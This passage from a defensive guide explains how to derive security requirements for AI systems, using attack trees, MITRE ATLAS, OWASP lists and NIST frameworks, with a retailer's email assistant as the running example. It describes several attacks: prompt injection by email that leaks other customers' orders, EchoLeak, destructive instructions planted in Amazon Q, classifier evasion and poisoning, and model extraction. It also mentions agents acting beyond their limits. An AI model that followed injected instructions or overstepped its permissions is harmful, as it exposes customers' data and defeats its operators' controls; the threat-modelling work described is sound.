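A team working through an AI catalogue could overlook email address forgery, an old attack that doesn't involve AI. The specimen requirement for the assistant depends on the sender's "verified address", so if the mail server verifies addresses badly, the assistant can follow the requirement exactly and still give a stranger someone else's order.

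An *attack tree* starts from a harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, then the ways of reaching it, and divides each way into smaller steps. Alternatives need only one success, while steps joined by "and" must all succeed. Here is a small tree for the retailer:

- **Goal: obtain a refund that the retailer doesn't owe**
  - Get a false claim treated as honest:
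    - reword the claim until the classifier accepts it, **or** poison the classifier's next training set; **and**
    - get an employee to approve the reply
  - **Or** let the classifier flag the claim, and send a forged receipt
  - **Or** have an accomplice on the staff issue the refund

The tree shows how the attacks compare. The retailer could spend months hardening its classifier against evasion, and a fraudster could still get a refund by editing a receipt. If an employee checks receipts against the order database, that attack becomes harder and hardening the classifier becomes more worthwhile. A catalogue can't include this comparison because it depends on how each company handles refunds.

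A weakness of both methods is that they depend on the diagram and the people reading it. STRIDE won't uncover a data flow that is missing from the diagram. It can also generate trivial threats almost without limit, so the team needs a stopping rule. In an attack tree, the team can sensibly stop extending a branch when it reaches a specific action that someone could prevent, detect or accept.

### How complete and repeatable the lists are

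The research gives a team little reason to assume that any threat list is complete. Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that there is no agreed benchmark for a threat model. Without one, researchers can compare two lists but can't readily tell what share of the real threats either contains.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They used a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the expected minimum. The frameworks averaged 1.231 on threats from non-determinism, meaning that agents can behave differently on the same input, and 1.340 on data leakage. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%.

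These poor scores partly reflect how the researchers made their list. They had a language model propose about 1,700 candidate threats from a long description of multi-agent systems, and an expert in such systems did the first review. They required the model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single models. A list that leaves out well-documented threats will make existing documents look incomplete. Some entries also overlap, which inflates the count. For example, hidden tool use behind inline suggestions appears under two headings.

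OWASP's figure of 65.3% does not mean that it covers about two-thirds of the threats, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category. The two results are consistent if the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum, which would make OWASP's average just under 2 points out of a possible 3. The study is good evidence that catalogues built around single models leave gaps when agents work together, but it doesn't measure how much a typical team would miss.

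It is also a useful source of candidate threats. Several concern approval screens. For example, a harmless label such as "update customer record" can hide a change to a live database, or reviewers can see so many requests that they approve them unread. The retailer relies on employees to catch bad drafts, so both threats belong in its register. An employee can't tell from a polite, accurate reply that the assistant read 50 other customers' orders to write it.

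Language models can produce long lists of threats, but there is much less evidence that the lists are good. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose giving a model the system's diagrams, its requirements and earlier threat models, then checking its output automatically. In an early trial, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo to model threats to a simple application. The model offered to use OWASP's list or ATLAS, which they found encouraging enough to continue. They didn't measure how many threats it found or missed, and the model is now very old. Today's models would surely do better, but the trial can't show by how much. For now, a team can reasonably ask a model for additional candidate threats and apply the same test of preconditions to them, but it shouldn't let the model decide which threats to drop.

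Repeatability is a separate problem from the quality of the list, since two people could reproduce the same bad one. Huang and colleagues address repeatability by automating part of the assessment. An assessor examines evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, then scores each safeguard from 0 to 3 according to written criteria. Fixed rules, built from one release of ATLAS, convert these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique. The same scores always give the same result, and they proved that strengthening a safeguard never raises a technique's feasibility level.

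The method was tested on five open-source projects, first as they stood and then with one group of safeguards raised to the top score. In KServe, which runs models for other software, the number of attack techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9. In vLLM, which does similar work, it rose from 0 to 9. A combined index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe and from 324 to 266 for a project called Cassava Example. The rating of the worst-rated technique didn't improve, because the safeguards against that technique were outside the group.

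The researchers changed only the scores in this experiment, so the results show how the rules respond but don't show that the projects would be harder to break. People still have to score the evidence and decide which safeguards count towards which ATLAS mitigation. Rules built from ATLAS also can't rate attacks that ATLAS doesn't include.

A small team can apply the principle without the software. Two people can select threats separately, using the same catalogue editions and system diagram, and then compare their lists. They will often disagree because they believe different things about the system, and it takes little effort to find that out before anyone writes a requirement.

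### Laboratory attacks and real incidents

Threat catalogues may record what researchers can do more often than what criminals do, so a team that relies on them could spend its budget on attacks that nobody commits. More than half of the threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected came from research papers. CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems, yet its leading example is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's own red team. The red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a copy. They then found inputs that fooled the copy and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The exercise is strong evidence that extraction can lead to evasion on a working system, but it doesn't show how often criminals try it.

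The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and also criticises gaps in its coverage of agents. MITRE has since narrowed those gaps. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project ending with the April 2026 updates contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with a particular focus on agents and language models. MITRE also investigates some incidents as they happen. For instance, its *OpenClaw Investigation* matched ATLAS techniques to reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that works across its users' systems without constant supervision.

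OWASP's incident data provide the most direct test of how practitioners rank threats. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. Practitioners had voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

OWASP attributes the gap to defence. It argues that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This may be true, but it is an inference, and other explanations fit the same data. A victim may never notice that an email caused a leak. Whoever files the report may record the leak but not its cause, so the incident would be counted as disclosure. Attackers may also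 still find it easier to use stolen passwords. An organisation with good logs can check part of this. If the retailer searches a year of email for text addressed to a model and finds hundreds of attempts, the low public count shouldn't reassure it.

Practitioners ranked misinformation, OWASP's term for false or unsupported output that appears credible, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. Part of the difference may come from the harm database, since such databases include mistakes as well as attacks. The result still matters to the retailer, because an assistant that invents a returns policy can cost it money even when no fraudster is involved.

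Well-known cases need the same care. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of agent goal hijack and Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse. Security researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it with no known victims. An outsider inserted destructive instructions into a released version of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Only the Amazon case involved a real attacker, but both attacks could get through a commercial product's defences.

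Krawczyk and colleagues found quality problems throughout the public record. They consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, the most mature and reliable sources. The archive held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but this count mixes attacks with accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Contributors also fill in optional details, such as the attacker's intent, inconsistently. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. The public record is clearly thin, but Krawczyk and colleagues don't state how many papers they screened, so their ranking of the sources is best taken as informed judgement.

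When incident records are this thin, the lack of a known incident is a weak reason to drop a threat. The register should instead keep the ATLAS maturity level, which can then inform the likelihood rating. An attack that is only at the feasible level and needs both the classifier's weights and a specialist can reasonably rank low. Indirect prompt injection should rank higher whatever the incident count, because an attacker can try it against the retailer just by sending an email.

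### Threats without an outside attacker

Most of these threat landscapes start with an attacker trying to gain access, so it is easy to overlook people who already have access and AI systems that cause harm without being attacked.

An insider can meet preconditions that would stop an outsider. A fraud ring would need months of plausible claims to poison the retailer's classifier from outside. An employee could poison it without a technical attack by marking a friend's false claims as honest, because the retraining job would use those verdicts. Least privilege helps little here because judging claims is the employee's job, so the retailer should consider other measures, such as having a second person recheck a sample of verdicts. Huang and colleagues include an insider who can read, add or manipulate data among their attackers. A team using catalogues without such a category should add one.

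Threat registers for agents also need to cover harm that no attacker causes. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous model output as well as from manipulation. The tenth entry in its agent list, Rogue Agents, goes further, and the personal site felipepenha summarises it as loss of control or emergent behaviour that takes an agent outside its limits. The evaluation incidents at Anthropic were of this general kind, and a team that looked only for malicious input would not have covered them in its register.

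To find these threats, the team can return to the inventory and list, for each asset, everyone with legitimate access and the worst each could do, deliberately or by mistake. For each of the agent's permissions, the team can assume the agent uses it at the wrong moment, with no attacker involved, and write down the result. The team can then enter "employee", "supplier" or "none" in the register's "actor" field.

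The retailer's assistant has permission to search orders, which creates a threat of this sort. If an honest customer mistypes an order number, the assistant may search everyone's orders for a close match and describe a stranger's purchase in the draft. The specimen requirement forbids this, but its test uses only malicious emails, so an assistant could pass the test and still make this mistake when a customer is honest.

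## Rating risks and choosing security outcomes with two NIST frameworks

The retailer's threat register now lists malicious emails, a mistyped order number and a backdoor in a rented model, in no particular order. To decide which threats to spend money on, the team first rates each one by likelihood and harm. Then, for every risk it won't accept, it chooses security outcomes that would reduce it. The AI RMF helps the team prepare the rating, NIST's SP 800-30 provides the rating method, and the Cybersecurity Framework provides the outcomes.

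### What the AI RMF offers a requirements writer

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. *Map* covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks, and *Manage* covers deciding how to respond to them and planning for incidents. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, and to repeat the work as the system and its uses change.

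Security takes up a small part of the framework. "Secure and resilient" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use, and resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or at least degrade safely. NIST gives the subject two paragraphs, in which it mentions evasion, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data through the system's interface, and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for guidelines.

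A few of the subcategories are still useful to someone writing security requirements:

| Subcategory | What it calls for | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI | Employees answer from templates if the supplier's model misbehaves |
| MAP 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | A written rule on which risks block a launch |
| MAP 1.6 | System requirements that the relevant people have supplied and understand | Customer service staff review the limits on order lookups |
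| MAP 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each impact, based on past use, incident reports or other data | The ratings in the threat register |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Measurement of the most significant risks first, and a record of those nobody can measure | The register marks a backdoor in the rented model as untested |
| MEASURE 2.7 | A documented evaluation of security and resilience | The results of the 400-email test |

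MAP 1.6 gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as an example of a system requirement, but no tester could check it as worded. The framework is useful for explaining why a requirement is needed, but it is a poor model for how to word one.

Its most practical contribution is risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST doesn't prescribe a level but expects executives to take responsibility for the decision. The retailer's management might decide that the assistant can't launch while any risk is rated high, that a moderate risk needs a named manager's written approval and a review date, and that low risks stay in the register without further work. It should decide this before anyone rates a threat, because a manager who has already seen the ratings and wants to launch can set the tolerance just high enough to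 accept the worst of them.

Someone outside the project also needs to read the register. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends feeding such registers into an enterprise-wide risk profile, so that senior leaders see technology risks beside the others they manage. Otherwise, the team that builds the assistant would decide alone how much of the company's reputation to risk on it.

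NIST advises treating the highest risks first and stopping development or deployment if severe harm is occurring or imminent. As an initial guess before rating the risks, it suggests giving higher priority to systems that learn from personal data or whose outputs affect people. Lower priority may suit a system that interacts only with other computers and learns from non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment. NIST cautions that such systems can still have downstream effects on safety, so a model that reads sensors on factory machines shouldn't wait if a missed warning can injure the operator.

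The framework contains no likelihood scale, no catalogue of controls and no pass marks. NIST also left measuring the framework's effectiveness to future work, so following it is weak evidence that a system is secure.

Citations of a subcategory should include the framework's version, because the numbers may change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced in 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* still described the new version as in progress. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits needn't touch the security subcategories, but Govern has a category on workforce diversity, and deleting it could renumber the ones after it. In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note for a profile that will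 adapt the framework for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. US documents have switched to "Super Intelligence", but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

### Rating a threat with SP 800-30

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, is older than today's language models, but its method doesn't depend on the technology. An outline on the website of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, presents the method as a chain. A threat source has some capability, intent and choice of target, and may start an attack. The attack meets the system's vulnerabilities and its controls, and may cause harm. The assessor therefore makes three ratings:

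1. How likely is it that someone tries the attack?
2. If someone tries, how likely is it that harm follows?
3. How bad would the harm be, for the organisation and for others, such as its customers?

The first two ratings give an overall likelihood, which is combined with the impact to give the risk. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates the first two with a website that attackers might flood with traffic. One is the chance of an attack, and the other is the chance that an attack takes the site down. The institute promotes a rival method, but the paper's complaint that NIST's terms are confusing is partly fair, since "likelihood of threat event initiation" just means the chance that somebody tries an attack.

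SP 800-30 uses five levels, each with a range of scores: very low (0–4), low (5–20), moderate (21–79), high (80–95) and very high (96–100). The scores aren't strictly probabilities, but reading them as percentages over a fixed period, such as a year, lets a team check its ratings with arithmetic. The guide's matrix for overall likelihood is:

| Chance that someone tries | Harm: very low | Harm: low | Harm: moderate | Harm: high | Harm: very high |
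|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |

The columns show the chance that harm follows an attempt. A second matrix combines the result with the impact:

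| Overall likelihood | Impact: very low | Impact: low | Impact: moderate | Impact: high | Impact: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

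NIST offers both matrices as starting points that an organisation can adapt.

#### A worked example

One of NIST's use cases is a model that predicts machine failures from sensor data. Suppose a factory uses such a model to schedule repairs. The sensors send vibration and temperature readings through a gateway that doesn't check their source. An attacker on the factory's network could replace a failing machine's readings with ones from when it was healthy. The model would predict no failure, so nobody would replace the machine's worn bearing, and the production line would stop. The figures below are invented.

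The factory has had a labour dispute, and a competitor suffered sabotage last year. The team therefore estimates a 30% chance that someone will attempt the attack over the next year, which is moderate.

*Chance that harm follows.* This is the chance that false readings get through the gateway multiplied by the chance that the model then misses the failure. The team estimates the first at 90%. To measure the second, testers replay healthy readings in place of a failing machine's, and the model misses the failure in 38 of 40 trials, or 95%. The product is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which is high.

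*Overall likelihood.* Moderate and high give moderate in the first matrix. The arithmetic agrees: 0.30 × 0.855 is about 26%.

*Impact.* The line would stop for three days, costing $120,000 a day, and the repair would cost $40,000, for a total of $400,000. The company rates losses from $250,000 to $1 million as high, so the impact is high.

Moderate likelihood and high impact give a moderate risk rating in the second matrix. The expected loss is about 0.26 × $400,000, or roughly $103,000 a year.

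The team can now compare remedies. If each sensor signs its readings, the gateway can reject any that come from elsewhere, and the attacker has to tamper with the sensor itself. If this cuts the chance of false readings getting through from 90% to 10%, the chance that an attempt leads to harm falls to 9.5%, and both the overall likelihood and the risk fall to low. The expected annual loss drops to about $11,000, so signing is worth up to $91,000 a year on this threat alone.

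The factory could instead keep a spare bearing, which would shorten the stoppage to one day and reduce the impact to $160,000, which the company counts as moderate. The expected loss would fall by 60%, but the risk would still be rated moderate because five levels are too coarse to show the improvement. They can also group very different risks together. For example, a 22% chance of an attempt with an 82% chance of harm falls in the same cell as 78% with 94%, although the second is four times as likely to cause harm. The levels are good enough for sorting a long risk register, but when a team must choose between two remedies within one budget, it should compare the underlying numbers.

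#### Rating the retailer's register

For a language model, the likelihood rating depends as much on how many attempts it covers as on the estimated chance that each one succeeds. In the earlier example, each malicious email has a 1% chance of succeeding, which counts as "very low", but the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%, which counts as "high". The rating should therefore cover everything an attacker could reasonably try in the period being assessed.

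Unlike attacks, accidents such as mistyping an order number are unintentional, so SP 800-30 bases their first rating on frequency. It rates an event very high if it happens more than 100 times a year and very low if it happens less than once in ten years.

Some of the retailer's ratings might look like this, on the assumption that a search of last year's email turned up hundreds of messages with text addressed to a model:

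| Threat | Tried, or occurs | Harm follows | Overall | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant reveal another customer's order | Very high | High | Very high | High | High |
| An honest customer mistypes an order number, and the reply describes a stranger's purchase | Very high | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| An employee marks a friend's false refund claims as honest | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
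| A fraudster copies the classifier and practises on the copy | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Someone plants a backdoor in the rented model and uses it against the retailer | Very low | Low | Very low | Very high | Low |

If a safeguard already exists, the team should rate the threat once without it and once with it. The second rating is the residual risk, which the team should compare with the tolerance.

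### When the likelihoods are guesses

The 30% in the factory example is invented, and an estimate for a real factory might not have much more evidence behind it. A new attack has no past cases to count, and the public record of AI incidents is thin. An assessor can still guess "moderate", and the matrices will turn that guess into an official-looking rating. The difficulties NIST lists include the lack of agreed ways to measure AI risk and the gap between laboratory measurements and what happens in use. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high or low.

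This objection is right about the numbers, but the team can still rank some risks. The easiest way is to use a range. Suppose the factory's security manager puts the chance of an attempt at 5% and the plant manager puts it at 75%. If the chance that harm follows is high, the first matrix gives moderate for both estimates, and the risk stays moderate. Every estimate from 5% to 79% gives the same answer, so the managers would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them believed the chance was below 5% or at least 80%. If a range crosses one of those lines, the team knows where more evidence would be worth gathering.

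A team can also rate impact first. The retailer knows what its order records contain and how many customers it has, so it can estimate the harm from a leak without knowing anything about attackers. It then treats every threat above a chosen impact, whatever the likelihood. US federal agencies do something similar when they pick a control baseline by impact. This approach corrects a weakness in the second matrix, where a very low likelihood turns even a very high impact into a low risk. That matrix gives the backdoor in the rented model a low rating, like the copied classifier. But the backdoor's impact is too large to leave untreated because of a guess about likelihood, and the retailer can reduce it with little effort by limiting what the model can reach. Rating by impact alone makes almost any threat to a valuable asset look serious, so likelihood is still useful for ordering the high-impact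 threats, such as putting malicious emails before backdoors.

Developers can also choose which attackers a system should withstand, instead of estimating how likely they are to attack. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels for developers who want to prevent theft of their weights. A system at level 1 should withstand amateurs; at level 2, professionals making opportunistic attempts; at level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; at level 4, routine operations by the most capable states; and at level 5, those states' top-priority operations. A company that chooses level 3 has to build a system that a syndicate would probably fail to break, and testers can try the attacks a syndicate could carry out.

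The company still has to judge who would try to attack it, which involves some guesswork, but this is easier than estimating a percentage, and an outsider can challenge the judgement. The levels suit threats where an attacker needs more resources to beat a better defence, such as stealing weights from a guarded server. They suit prompt injection badly, because an amateur with an email account may find a wording that works. "Secure against amateurs" is therefore already a demanding standard for the retailer's assistant.

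It makes sense for most teams to rate impact first, give likelihoods as ranges, and use capability tiers only for assets that a well-funded attacker would want. Beside each estimate, the register should record whether it is based on a test result, a count from the logs or someone's opinion. Opinions are acceptable if they are clearly labelled.

### From risks to outcomes with the Cybersecurity Framework

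The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 sorts security outcomes under six functions. *Govern* covers strategy, roles, policy and suppliers. *Identify* covers knowing the organisation's assets and risks. *Protect* covers safeguards such as access limits and backups, and *Detect* covers noticing attacks and failures. *Respond* covers containing an incident, and *Recover* covers restoring service afterwards. The AI RMF also has a function called Govern, so a trace should include the framework's name. The Cybersecurity Framework divides its functions into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each of which states one outcome.

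The ratings help a team choose among outcomes. Protect outcomes mostly lower the chance that an attempt causes harm, as signed readings did in the factory. Respond and Recover outcomes mostly lower the impact, as the spare bearing did. Detect outcomes do little by themselves, but they let people respond before the damage grows. Few outcomes affect whether a stranger attempts an attack. When attempts are very likely, the team should therefore look for outcomes that reduce the harm from each attempt, and some that work after the first safeguard has failed.

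An accident in 1961 shows why one safeguard isn't enough. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the last one held. If the retailer put its order-access check and its query alarm in the same piece of code, one bug could likewise disable both.

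To turn a choice of outcomes into a plan, the framework uses *profiles*. A current profile records which outcomes the organisation achieves now and how well. A target profile records what it wants to achieve, given its risks and its tolerance. The team sets the scope, gathers evidence, fills in both profiles and lists the differences, and each difference that matters becomes work to do. Part of the retailer's comparison might read:

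| Outcome, in brief | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-05: contracts include security requirements for suppliers | The contract covers price and uptime | The supplier also gives notice before it changes the model |
| PR.AA-05: access follows least privilege | The assistant's account can read every order | The account can read only the orders of the customer it is answering |
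| PR.DS-01: stored data stay confidential, intact and available | Any customer service employee can alter an old refund verdict | A change to an old verdict needs a second person, and the log names both |
| DE.CM-09: staff monitor software and its data for signs of trouble | Alarms cover the servers but not the assistant's queries | A person gets an alert when one email leads to queries about several customers |
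| RS.MI-01: staff contain incidents | Only two engineers can switch off the assistant | The manager on duty can switch it off within ten minutes |
| RC.RP-03: staff check backups before restoring from them | Nobody keeps last month's classifier | The team keeps three earlier versions and tests one before restoring it |

The gap in PR.AA-05 comes first because it makes the only high-rated risk possible. Closing it would also stop the assistant from describing a stranger's purchase when a customer mistypes an order number. The gap in PR.DS-01 concerns a moderate risk, so management's rule requires a manager's approval and a review date if the retailer launches before closing that gap.

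People tend to fill in current profiles from policy documents, which describe what was intended. The retailer may have had a least-privilege policy for years even though the assistant's account can still read every order. Each entry should cite evidence a sceptic could check, such as the account's actual permissions. Target profiles go wrong when they try to cover too much. If the team marks all 106 outcomes as essential, it hasn't set any priorities, and it will later have to choose among them based on budget instead of risk.

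The entries in the target column are more specific than the outcomes but not yet specific enough to be requirements. For example, "The account can read only the orders of the customer it is answering" doesn't specify how the system identifies that customer or what a tester should try.

### The Cyber AI Profile draft

A *community profile* is a set of priorities that a group of organisations can share, which saves each of them from starting with a blank target profile. The Cyber AI Profile, the December 2025 draft by Megas and colleagues, is a community profile for AI. It goes through all 106 subcategories and adds considerations specific to AI where there are any. The considerations fall into three focus areas:

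- *Secure* concerns protecting AI systems, their supply chains and the data they depend on.
- *Defend* concerns using AI to improve an organisation's defences, for example by sorting security alerts.
- *Thwart* concerns resisting attackers who use AI themselves, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

A team deriving requirements for an AI system needs the Secure column first, because it is the only one about attacks on such systems. Thwart applies to the whole organisation, including parts that use no AI, but it can still change a rating. For example, if cheap AI lets a fraudster write 10,000 different emails instead of 300, at least one is more likely to succeed. Defend matters when the AI system is itself a security tool. The retailer's fraud classifier is close to being one, and the Defend consideration of setting a confidence threshold below which a person takes over would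 suit it well.

Each subcategory has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". A 3 doesn't mean that an organisation can skip the outcome, and no number reflects how hard the outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust it. Three rows from the Govern table show what a reader gets:

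| Subcategory | Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | From the draft's considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05 | The organisation knows what it relies on, and tells the people concerned | 1 | 2 | 3 | "Guardrails and backup plans are established and implemented." |
| GV.RM-01 | "Risk management objectives are established and agreed to by organizational stakeholders" | 3 | 2 | 3 | For Secure: "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." |
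| GV.RM-02 | "Risk appetite and risk tolerance statements are established, communicated, and maintained" | 2 | 2 | 1 | "The risk tolerance for AI needs to be reevaluated on a frequent basis" |

The row for GV.OC-05 is useful to the retailer. According to the draft, AI output is unpredictable, so people who rely on a system need to know when it makes mistakes and what to do then. The retailer can therefore require that employees be able to answer customers without the assistant. The row for GV.RM-01 mostly refers the team to its existing security programme. The team also needs to check the draft's priorities against the register. Understanding legal and contractual duties (GV.OC-03) gets only a 3 under Secure, but a retailer that sends customers' addresses to an outside supplier has good reason to treat it as a 1.

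Each row also lists SP 800-53 controls. NIST copied them from its existing mapping between that catalogue and the Cybersecurity Framework, so nobody chose them with AI in mind. Many rows also cite "LLM03 Supply Chain" from OWASP's list of language-model risks, using the 2025 edition's numbering. Both columns are starting points and shouldn't be copied directly into a trace.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports more than 1,400 public comments in 144 submissions. Over half were technical comments on the considerations. Commenters wanted NIST to explain and adjust the priorities, and to clarify what it meant by "standard cybersecurity practices apply". They asked for more on agents, supply chains and bills of materials for AI, which list the models, data and software in a system. They also wanted sortable tables.

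At a workshop on 14 January 2026, participants raised some of the same points. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists calls for consistent terms, specific risk-based guidance and worked use cases. Participants also worried about how long the profile would stay valid as AI changes. According to NIST, a similar complaint had come up in earlier working sessions, that organisations had a "strong need for risk assessment guidance". A column of priorities doesn't meet that need, because every system gets the same 1s, 2s and 3s, whether it is an assistant with access to every order or a chatbot with access only to the opening hours.

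NIST (2026) scheduled three online sessions for April and May to work through the feedback, the first partly on the wording of the priorities. In mid-November, NIST's project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The roadmap shows an initial public draft, possibly a second public draft, and another workshop before the final version. The December 2025 text therefore predates the initial public draft, and it includes a warning of significant changes to come. A team can use it now as a list of prompts, but the trace should cite the Cybersecurity Framework subcategory, which is stable, and mention the profile only as the reason for a priority.

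### Functions, lifecycles and threats as starting points

So far, the derivation has used lifecycle phases to find assets, threat catalogues to find attacks, and functions to choose outcomes. Ee and colleagues compare these three approaches to managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

In their comparison, a functional approach, such as either NIST framework, covers activities that protect against many threats at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but its users can find it hard to set priorities and judge which threats they have covered. A lifecycle approach gets people to deal with security during design and keep monitoring after release. However, it can miss activities that belong to no single phase, such as governance, and it leaves out what outsiders are doing. A threat-based approach starts from what attackers do, so it misses harm that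 no attacker causes.

Ee and colleagues applied two of the approaches, functions and lifecycle phases, to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found little on governance, on pre-release reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, or on monitoring and incident response after release. This is a modest demonstration because the commitments were short and general, but a list of attacks wouldn't reveal gaps of this kind.

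In October 2023, they advised developers to begin with the functional approach because it was the most detailed of the three. That reason is weaker now, because MITRE ATLAS, which they considered a solid start with limited detail on frontier AI, has since grown a great deal. They were also asking how a company should review all of its safety work, which requires breadth first, and functions provide it. A team writing requirements for one assistant needs to know what could happen to that assistant. If the team started from 106 outcomes, it would have no basis for choosing among them.

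Once the team has linked outcomes to every risk above its tolerance, it can still use the functions to check its work by sorting each risk's outcomes by function and looking for gaps. If the retailer had dealt with malicious emails entirely through Protect outcomes, it would have no way to notice the first one that got through. The team can also look for target outcomes that aren't linked to any risk in the register. GV.SC-05 would be one if the team had forgotten to record the threat that a supplier changes its model without notice. In that case it should add the threat, because someone reading the trace later might otherwise see no purpose for the contract term and negotiate it away.

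## Selecting controls from NIST SP 800-53

"A person gets an alert when one email leads to queries about several customers" describes a result the retailer wants. To get it, the team needs safeguards that someone can install and maintain. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of such safeguards, which it calls controls. Teams usually start with a ready-made set of controls instead of searching the whole catalogue for each risk, then adapt the set to their system and add whatever the AI parts need. Adding controls for the AI parts is the hardest step because NIST's guidance on it is still at an early stage.

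### How the catalogue works

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53, 2020) sorts more than a thousand controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control or SR for supply chain risk management. The controls address attacks, natural disasters and human error, such as a customer mistyping an order number.

In the label SC-7(10), SC is the System and Communications Protection family, and SC-7 is its Boundary Protection control. The 10 in brackets marks an *enhancement*, an addition that strengthens the control, in this case by preventing data from being smuggled out. Some NIST documents write the same label as SC-07(10). The family code SI stands for System and Information Integrity, not "Super Intelligence", so SI-4 is ordinary system monitoring.

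Many controls contain *parameters*, which are blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-5, for example, requires vulnerability scanning at a frequency the organisation chooses. Until the organisation fills in the blank, nobody can check whether it complies.

NIST also distinguishes between functionality and assurance. A control with a functional role, such as an access check, acts directly against attacks. A control with an assurance role, such as a code review, provides grounds for confidence that other safeguards work. A list made up mostly of assurance controls can look thorough but leave an order database open to attack.

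### From impact level to control baseline

FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, defines separate ratings for the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. FIPS 200 gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings, and NIST's SP 800-53B assigns a control baseline to each level.

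The retailer might rate its support system moderate for confidentiality, because a leak of addresses could do customers significant harm. It might also rate integrity moderate, but rate availability low because employees can answer emails by hand for a few days. The system is then moderate overall, and the team starts from the moderate baseline.

The retailer rated the impact of the same leak as high in the threat register, using a five-level scale with thresholds it had chosen. The team should therefore use the descriptions in FIPS 199 to rate the impact again, rather than copy the word "high" from the register. The register also ranks individual threats, while FIPS 199 sets a starting point for the whole system.

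Taking the highest rating is simple but can add unnecessary controls. If the retailer's order data needed high confidentiality, the high baseline would also include availability safeguards that the system doesn't need. CNSSI 1253, the instruction that DoD follows, avoids some of this by keeping the three ratings separate. DoD also recommends reviewing an AI system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation, to check whether the system handles new types of data and belongs at another level. The retailer's assistant might need such a review if it began answering questions about medical products.

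### Tailoring and overlays

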